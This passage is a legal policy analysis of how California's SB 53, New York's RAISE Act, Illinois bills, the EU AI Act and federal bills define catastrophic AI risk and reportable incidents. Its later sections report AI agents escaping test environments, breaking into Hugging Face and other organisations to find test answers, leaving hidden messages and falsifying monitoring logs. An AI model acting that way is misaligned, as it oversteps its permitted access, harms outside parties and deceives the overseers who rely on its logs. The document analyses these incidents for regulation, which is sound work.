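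A legislature could keep the closed list for most duties and add a narrower requirement that each large developer disclose any other capability its staff had concluded could cause harm on the same scale. The company would not have to search for unknown dangers, and the state could penalise it only for hiding a conclusion it had reached. Some companies might respond by avoiding written conclusions, so the requirement would work best alongside whistleblower protection for employees who raised the same concern.

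## Laws and bills that draw the limits elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Its definition of that term is open-ended, with no casualty figure, no single-incident requirement and no closed list of conduct. Members of Congress and state legislators have also proposed limits that differ from those in California, New York and Illinois, and one Illinois bill used a similar definition to protect developers from lawsuits.

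### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on the model.

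The act has no exclusion for public information or for combination with other software, although a separate exemption covers military and national security systems. Several harms that the American definition leaves out could therefore count, including a criminal using a model to hack a hospital, a model stealing $1.2 billion through 600 separate frauds, and mass manipulation of voters.

The European definition is also limited, because it covers only risks "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which the act describes as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A danger that any small chatbot poses may therefore fall outside it. If 60 people died after separate conversations with a new model, its provider could argue that older and weaker chatbots also endanger vulnerable users. A regulator could answer that the new model is more persuasive, and the definition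 does not settle which of them is right.

A different term, "serious incident", determines what a provider must report. Under Article 3(49), it means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
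- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough for a serious incident, so each of the 60 deaths could count by itself, and nobody would have to decide whether they formed a single event.

### The 2025 Code of Practice

A definition this broad gives companies little guidance on what to test. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which providers can follow to show they comply with the act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

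Three of the code's four risks resemble items on the American list of conduct, but the code defines them more broadly. Cyber offence includes "enabling" large attacks, so it covers a model that helps a human hacker. The fourth risk, harmful manipulation, has no equivalent in the American definition. The code describes it as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

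The code also treats public information differently. Its test is whether a model significantly lowers the "barriers to entry" for someone seeking a weapon, which implies a comparison with what that person could do without the model. Difficulty in finding or understanding a published paper is also a barrier, so a model that led a novice to the right paper and explained it could count under the code, even if the state exclusion would remove the same output from the American definition.

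Signatories must then search for other systemic risks. They list the risks their model could pose in five broad categories taken from the act's definition, and check each one against the features of a systemic risk. The code's examples include major accidents and risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power. If a risk qualifies, signatories must treat it like the four named ones by testing the model, estimating how likely and severe the harm is, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards or hold the model back.

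This process covers slow and cumulative harm, but it does not require a company to find any. The code treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it arises quickly, which favours sudden disasters, but also if its effects compound or are hard to reverse, which fits the accumulative catastrophe that Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes. A provider could consider whether its model might gradually weaken people's influence over their institutions, conclude that the risk is not systemic, and do no further work on it. It would have to tell the EU's AI Office how it looked for risks, and the office could challenge its conclusion.

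In practice, the four named risks probably get most of the attention, because researchers have built tests for weapons knowledge and hacking, but no accepted test exists for damage to "society as a whole". The code still requires a company to consider such damage and explain its reasoning, which is more than any American law requires.

### What the wider definition costs

The European approach gives companies less certainty. The act does not specify how large a "significant" impact is, and two companies with similar models could produce different lists of risks in good faith. A mistake could lead the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainties for model developers, though its objection concerned the whole code and not just the definition.

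A signatory to the European code cannot know in advance that its search for risks was wide enough, whereas an American developer with a closed list can. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code and sell their models in both Europe and the United States. They already have to search for unlisted risks in Europe, so a similar duty in California would add much less work than starting from nothing.

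### Federal definitions without a death toll

Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026. Members had introduced several bills. One of the earliest, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, resembles the European approach more than the Californian one. The bill, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems.

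The US Senate bill S. 2938 uses "adverse AI incident" as its main term for harm. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), this includes "a loss-of-control scenario", a risk that a US adversary will turn a system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure and "a significant erosion of civil liberties". LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, adds "scheming behavior", such as deceiving human operators or hiding true capabilities, and major harm to economic competition or labour markets.

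None of these items depends on how many people die or how much property is lost. Several are risks or threats, so an adverse incident could occur before anyone was harmed. The items on civil liberties and labour markets cover diffuse harm, although "incident" is an awkward word for harm that might develop over ten years. The vagueness of these items matters less than it would in SB 53, because government evaluators would largely decide what to look for.

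The bill has made little progress. It was introduced on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, and referred to the Senate commerce committee, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a "covered incident". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The state definition of catastrophic risk lacks this exclusion. The bill also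 covers only systems that a company offers to others.

A testing exclusion makes sense for harm that stays inside the test. Developers need to see dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, and they would test less if every failure could lead to a shutdown order. But Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent using an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Read literally, the bill's exclusion would cover the breach that prompted it. A better exclusion would end once the effects of a test reached someone else's computers. In late November the bill was still with the House homeland security committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

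### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, stays much closer to the state definition. The House text has the same casualty and property thresholds, single-incident requirement and rule on share value, and its three express exclusions are the same in substance.

The bill would partly close the largest gap in the states' list of conduct by having its weapons item cover help with "a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon". If a criminal directed a model to write a program that shut down a hospital's network, the program might be a cyber weapon, and the attack could then meet the definition even if a human supervised the model. However, the bill does not define "cyber weapon", and it covers only help of a kind that "is not publicly available".

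The bill also keeps the exclusion for "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A state legislature could defend this clause as a way to avoid interfering with federal operations, but Congress doesn't have that reason because it can regulate federal agencies. In this bill, the exclusion is a decision to let the risk assessments leave out lawful government use.

The bill would also use the same definition for more than the state laws do. Private auditors licensed by the Department of Commerce would judge whether each very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Harms outside the definition would not count against the model, but the bill does not limit which benefits count in its favor. Suppose a model's medical advice saves 1,000 lives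 a year in separate cases and contributes to 200 deaths in others. An auditor could count the lives saved but would leave out the deaths, because they did not arise from a single incident.

The definition also limits the government's emergency powers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. An order could also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, although the state definition mostly doesn't cover such distilled models. But the secretary could not issue an order over a wave of small frauds, because no single fraud would be large enough to meet the definition.

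As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains, this would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The provision would also bind the president. Other agencies would keep their existing powers over harms outside the definition. The exclusions would therefore prevent the commerce secretary from acting against some dangers while leaving other officials freer to act against them.

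The bill lets Commerce raise the computing and financial thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The department must consider efficiency gains when it reviews the thresholds, but if those gains made smaller models dangerous, it could not extend the law to cover them.

### Displacing state law

The FRONTIER Act could also replace the state definitions. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the aim as a uniform national standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement on outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers".

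Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the word "new" might seem to protect existing laws.

The ban on state transparency and audit rules depends on the term "catastrophic risks", so a state could probably still require developers to publish assessments of scattered fraud or gradual job loss. The ban on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a phrase that does not depend on the definition of catastrophic risks. A state might therefore be able to require a company to assess a diffuse harm in advance but not to report it afterwards.

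The ban also protects more companies than the bill regulates, because it covers obligations on anyone who builds or trains an AI model, while the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers. A state could be unable to require incident reports from the developer of a smaller but dangerous model, and no federal rule would require them instead.

This bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but not how people use them. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers a narrower subject but has no expiry date. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of catastrophic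 risk largely matched the state laws.

A fixed federal definition is a particular problem if new dangers appear quickly. At the panel Keith reported on, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

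Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied that companies need one approach across the country, and worried that states could define AI products differently. On catastrophic risk, however, three states have adopted almost identical definitions without any federal law. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws create a national standard before Congress acts. The argument for replacing the state laws is therefore mainly about differences that may come later.

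Trahan has since moved away from fully displacing state laws. On 19 November 2026 she published an outline that would turn section 9(b) into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive. A state that deleted the single-incident requirement could make a good case that its law meets that test. The result is less clear for a state that widened its definition but set lower penalties. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

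The FRONTIER Act remained in committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach a vote in December. The midterm elections have changed the bill's prospects, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

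### Other state bills

Some state bills cover everyday harms alongside catastrophic ones. In Illinois, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan". The plan would have addressed disasters and also harm to children, even without a high death toll. The Senate's bill of the same name went to the committee on AI and social media in February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261*. The state instead enacted SB 315, which does not require a child protection plan.

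Fiefia's proposal in Utah would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it next session. Utah's legislators will then have to decide whether to adopt California's exclusions along with its wording.

Early 2025 versions of SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Those bodies' plans had to address "high-impact risks", including cyber threats, weapons, "malign persuasion" and model autonomy. The list had no casualty threshold and, unlike SB 53's, included persuasion. AB 1405, a California bill on AI auditors, dealt in its 2025 form with who may audit AI systems, so it had less need to define a catastrophe.

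### When the definition limits liability

In all the laws and most of the bills discussed so far, a company has fewer duties if a harm falls outside the definition. The effect reverses when the definition determines which harms a company cannot be sued for, because victims can then sue as usual over any harm outside it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. Families whose relatives died because such a developer was careless but not reckless would have had no claim against it.

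The bill's definition of critical harm closely follows the one in New York's first RAISE Act. Both set the threshold at 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and neither requires the harm to come from a single incident or contains express exclusions. The bill's definition covers more crimes because it includes those based on ordinary negligence. This breadth would have protected developers, although it would have burdened them in a law that imposed duties.

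A developer with a similar safety protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for the Code of Practice. Agreeing to manage the EU's broad category of risks could therefore have helped a company avoid paying for disasters in Illinois.

Suppose a frontier model guides a group through making a nerve agent. Its instructions closely match a published manual, and the attack kills 150 people.

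SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information helps developers, who can leave an excluded risk out of their assessments because it does not count as catastrophic. Victims' families can still sue, because SB 53 does not protect developers from such claims.

Under Illinois's SB 3444, the attack is a critical harm, so the families cannot recover damages from a developer that met the bill's conditions. If the bill had copied SB 53's definition, the attack would have been excluded from critical harm and the developer would have lost its protection. The families would still have had to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths, and the published manual would have helped the developer's defence.

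A developer would therefore want "substantially similar form" to be easy to satisfy when it faces duties, but strict when it seeks protection from lawsuits. To get that protection, it would also need its model to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, which it would normally deny in court.

Other limits reverse in the same way:

| Harm | Must the developer assess the risk under SB 53? | Protected from lawsuits under SB 3444? | Protected if SB 3444 used SB 53's definition? |
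|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent made with advice that matches a public manual; 150 deaths | No | Yes | No |
| Nerve agent made with unpublished expert advice; 60 deaths | Yes | No, because fewer than 100 people were killed or injured | Yes |
| 600 unsupervised frauds costing $1.2 billion in total | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |

*Protection assumes that the developer met the bill's other conditions.*

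Because Illinois's SB 3444 used a disaster threshold to limit liability, the bill as drafted would have had the odd effect of letting victims of a smaller attack, such as the 60-death one, sue while barring victims of a larger one. Lowering the threshold from 100 to "more than 50" widens the duties in SB 53, but in SB 3444 it would have taken away more people's right to compensation.

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. A reasonable argument for such a bill is that a company may be unable to insure itself against an enormous disaster, and that protection from lawsuits gives it a reason to publish a safety plan. Congress accepted a similar argument for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. But that act guaranteed money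 for victims, and reactor operators now pay into a shared compensation scheme, while SB 3444 had no such fund. Exchanging legal protection for safety plans also became less valuable once Illinois enacted SB 315, which will require large developers to publish the plans without giving them that protection.

SB 3444 had not passed when legislators approved SB 315. The Senate had sent it back to its Assignments committee a week earlier, on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue under it. That falls well short of immunity, because people can still bring ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product.

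The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors a narrower immunity. It would cover claims over "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless auditor could rely on the immunity if it approved a model that then helped to kill 60 people with a nerve agent. If the attack killed 45, the bill does not settle whether the immunity would apply. The families would argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised, so they could sue. The auditor would answer that the immunity depends on the model having posed a risk of many more deaths, not on the final toll.

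## What the exclusions do to reporting, whistleblowing and safety plans

A developer must decide whether a risk is catastrophic before it can tell which duties apply. Suppose a large developer finds that its new model would help a skilled criminal gang shut down hospital networks but could not carry out such an attack alone. Because people would direct the attacks, the risk is not catastrophic in the legal sense. The developer can leave it out of most of what it writes for the public and the state. A few duties still apply because they do not depend on the definition.

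### Safety plans and risk summaries

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines the safety plan, or "frontier AI framework", as written protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects. Four mention catastrophic risk by name: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, and internal use of models. The developer can omit the hospital risk from all four. But it must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, regardless of what a thief might do with them, so the plan still has to cover one way the gang might get the model.

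A developer may add the hospital risk voluntarily, but it is unclear whether the state could enforce any promise it makes about that risk. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The attorney general could argue that the whole published document is the framework. The developer could reply that a framework consists only of protocols for catastrophic risks, so promises about other risks fall outside it. The instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally favours the attorney general, but a cautious developer might put such promises in a separate document or not make them at all.

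This duty has already led to one public dispute. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such disputes depend on what the company chose to write in its framework, so companies have a reason to write less about risks they could lawfully omit.

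Part of the transparency report for each new model does not depend on the definition. In that part, every frontier developer must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. If the developer's terms prohibit hacking, the hospital risk might therefore appear as one line among the restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, but they can leave the hospital risk out of those summaries.

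Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the state must agree to a different schedule. These summaries matter because a company's most capable model is often unreleased, and its staff may use that model with fewer safeguards than customers get. The summaries are the only regular information the state gets about such models under the law, and they too can omit the hospital risk.

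The words "any assessment" also mean that a developer only has to pass on assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two researchers at the think tank LawAI, warn in their commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a rule of this kind rewards companies for assessing less unless the law also sets a minimum. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring the safety plan to describe how the developer assesses internal use, but it doesn't specify how thorough that assessment must be.

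### Redactions and misleading statements

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader can therefore usually see that something is missing, and an investigator could later demand the original.

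A developer that relies on an exclusion need not disclose that it considered the risk, name the exclusion or keep a record of its reasoning. If it decides that its model's advice on nerve agents is too close to a published manual to count, its public report will not mention nerve agents, and readers will have no way to check the comparison. A legislature could fix this without changing the definition by requiring developers to list the exclusions they relied on and keep a record of their reasons for five years. Developers could still redact details that would help an attacker.

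Developers may redact the documents they publish, but not the summaries of internal use they send to Cal OES. Officials may therefore learn more than the public, especially since those summaries are exempt from public records requests. Illinois goes further by giving independent auditors the unredacted versions of published documents. But the auditors check developers' compliance with the act, so they have no duty to examine a risk it excludes.

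SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Suppose the developer in the hospital example announces that its model is useless to hackers, knowing this is false. The first rule does not apply, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes help for human hackers. The second applies only if the developer had made a commitment about such help in its framework. Ordinary consumer protection law might still apply, since SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

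A statement can also be accurate under the statutory definition but misleading to the public. If the developer announced that its model posed "no catastrophic cyber risk", most readers would assume this covered attacks on hospitals by people using the model. The developer could reply that it meant the statutory term and spoke in good faith. A court might reject that defence if the developer knew how the public would understand the phrase. A short explanation of what the term omits would avoid the problem.

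### Whistleblowers

California's whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter of SB 53 with its own definition of catastrophic risk. That definition matches the main chapter's except that it uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". The employer must still be a frontier developer, but the dangerous model can be of any size. An employee who warns that a small model could guide a nerve agent attack is therefore protected, even though the company has no duty to assess that model. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft, but a court would probably apply it as written because the legislature defined the term separately for each chapter.

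The exclusions and built-in limits also narrow whistleblower protection. The whistleblower chapter protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the main chapter, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reports the hospital risk meets neither condition if the company applied the definition correctly. But if the employee reasonably believed that the model could attack hospitals by itself, the protection would apply even if later tests showed that it could not.

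An unprotected employee could rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects people who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. It offers little help here, because a company that builds a model useful to hackers does not necessarily break any law.

The chapter also covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who studies how a model manipulates its users may have no such responsibility. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors too, but late amendments removed them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AI companies often hire outside firms to test their models, so a tester at one of these firms may be the first to see a problem.

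Employees who do qualify have strong protection. Large developers must let them report concerns anonymously within the company, send them monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. In court, an employee need only show that the disclosure contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

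The engrossed Illinois bill has similar whistleblower rules but uses "frontier model" throughout, so a warning about a smaller model would not qualify. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's practices pose "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law does not refer to catastrophic risk, so an employee in New York who reported the hospital risk might have better protection than one in California, which has special whistleblower rules for AI.

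### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All three laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and they define the term in the same way. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this kills or physically injures someone;
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a loss of control over a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
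- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The rules on weights and loss of control do not mention catastrophic risk, so neither the express exclusions nor the built-in limits apply to them, and one injured person is enough to require a report. If a thief copies a model's weights and uses them to attack a hospital, injuring one patient, the developer must report it even though a person directed the attack. If a frontier model escapes control during lawful army use and injures one soldier, the developer must report that too, unless a federal contract or federal law overrides the duty.

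However, both rules require physical harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of a highly dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that stolen models and loss of control should be reportable even without an injury, because the state needs the information before people are hurt.

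California's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider version of the rule on weights, which also counts damage to or loss of property. This version only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, since they must be responsible for handling the risk of such incidents. It does not expand what a company must report.

The rule on harm from a catastrophic risk depends entirely on the definition. If a model steals $1.2 billion through 600 separate frauds, the developer probably has nothing to report, because no single incident reached the threshold. The rule is less clear when an attack that could have killed hundreds injures only five people. The natural reading is that a risk of mass casualties has not materialised until there are mass casualties, and Arnold and Llerena assume that the full threshold applies. They point out that the government would already know about a disaster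 of that size without a report from the company.

The rule on deception is the only one that can cover a near miss, because it requires no injury or damage. But it also depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not report a deceptive model if the only danger the deception reveals is outside that definition. For example, a model might falsify its records to hide that it was steering customers towards bad investments. The deception would be serious, but it might not show any greater chance of a disaster that meets the definition.

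### The exception for evaluations

The rule on deception does not apply in "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers try to get models to lie or switch off monitoring so that they can find these tendencies before release. Without the exception, developers might have to report their most useful tests as safety incidents, which would give them a reason to run fewer.

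"This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to get around its controls. A test of how well a model can hack is not designed to elicit such deception, so deception during a hacking test can still be reportable. Arnold and Llerena read the exception this way.

The exception for tests applies only to the rule on deception, and it covers only tests designed to produce deception. If a model injured someone after escaping control during a test of any kind, the developer would have to report the incident. Some press reports describe the exception more broadly than the text supports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models broke out. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation.

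The case is harder if researchers design a test to provoke deception and the model goes much further than they intended. It might deceive the engineers running the test as well as the fictional supervisor, and then reach another company's computers. The developer could argue that all of this happened in the context of the evaluation. A regulator could reply that nobody designed the test to elicit deception of the real engineers. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the exception better, because the danger was no longer confined to the exercise.

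### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first major test of these rules. Only SB 53 applied, because the New York and Illinois reporting duties do not begin until 2027. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or disabled. The models left the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

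Nobody has reported a death or injury. At the hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), OpenAI's witness testified that the company had found no evidence of access to its own customers' data, or of broad access to data belonging to Hugging Face's customers. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, confirmed that no human had directed the intrusion and said that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

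Snow did not explain which rule he had considered. The rules on weights and loss of control do not apply, because nobody was hurt. The rule on harm from a catastrophic risk does not apply either. The models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is listed conduct, but the known damage is far below $1 billion. Only the rule on deception could still apply, and it received almost no attention at the hearing. The background paper omits it, summarising reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

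Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also described the law as narrower than it is. She told the witnesses that a loss of control counted under the law only if it could reasonably be foreseen to lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That is close to the definition of catastrophic risk, but the rule on loss of control requires only one actual injury. OpenAI's witness declined to classify the incident legally until the company had finished its investigation, and noted that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings.

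Whether OpenAI had a duty to report therefore depends on three conditions in the rule on deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena found each one uncertain. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but noted that public reports did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

Better evidence of deception appeared after the hearing. According to Mission Local, the non-profit research group METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers use these logs to monitor their models, so falsifying them looks very much like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. An agent might have altered a log for some other reason, but the statute refers to a model that "uses deceptive techniques"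 and does not require proof of humanlike intent.

The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. Its test measured hacking ability, and nothing on record suggests that OpenAI designed it to find out whether agents would falsify logs.

The remaining condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They argue that almost any improvement in a model increases the damage it could do, and that a break-in with limited financial harm is far less severe than mass death or a billion-dollar loss. It also matters that the agents were looking for test answers and showed no sign of trying to destroy anything.

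The opposing argument is stronger than Snow's brief answer suggests. The list of conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control, and the agents did both without being told to attack an outside company. The rule requires only an increase in risk, so the incident need not have come close to a disaster. If models will break into an outside company's network to pass a test, a developer should consider it more likely that they would disrupt a hospital or power company for an equally trivial reason.

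The laws also do not specify the starting point for judging whether risk has "increased". It would be more sensible to compare the risk the incident revealed with what the public or the state had reason to expect than with the developer's own earlier estimate. If the developer's estimate were the starting point, a company that had already rated its model as extremely dangerous might have nothing to report, because the incident only confirmed its estimate, while a company that had underestimated the danger would have to report.

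OpenAI may well have had a duty to report once it knew about the falsified logs, though no court has ruled on this and one could reasonably decide otherwise. State attorney general Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in, and only he could sue for a penalty under SB 53.

California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer might discover a break-in immediately but learn weeks later that its model had falsified logs, and California's text does not settle which discovery starts the period. The New York State Senate's text is clearer because its 72-hour period can depend on what the developer has reason to believe, so new evidence about the logs could start it even if the developer already knew about the break-in.

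### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Its witness described the cases at the August hearing. The tests were meant to run offline, and the models had been told they were offline, but an outside firm that ran the tests had left an internet connection open. The organisations the models broke into had names similar to the fictional targets in the test.

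These cases are further from being reportable than the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic reported no effect on customer data, and nobody has reported an injury. Its witness testified that Claude did not break out of its test environment and that it attacked the organisations believing they were part of the exercise. She also said Claude had realised it had internet access, which makes that belief harder to assess. But nothing in her account suggests that Claude hid its actions from Anthropic, and the rule cannot apply unless the developer was deceived.

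The same witness said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models, so the developer would not have had to report even an injury caused by that model.

| Kind of incident | Does it depend on catastrophic risk? | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to, change to or theft of weights | No | No reported injury | No reported injury |
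| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Known damage far below the threshold | Known damage far below the threshold |
| Loss of control | No | No reported injury | No reported injury |
| Deception of the developer | Yes | Arguable, mainly because of the falsified logs | No reported deception |

Meta later disclosed that its AI systems had also gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

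### What the state and the public learned

Cal OES has a secure portal for reports under SB 53. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page for the unit that runs the portal, developers can use it to report critical safety incidents and submit summaries of internal-use risk in confidence. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He did not answer yes or no, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information and repeated that OpenAI's case had not met the threshold.

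The public does not know whether either company filed a formal report. Snow described the recent incidents as coming from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation", which suggests that his office did not first learn of them through a mandatory report. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the spokesperson did not name Cal OES. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist could not find out by requesting a copy.

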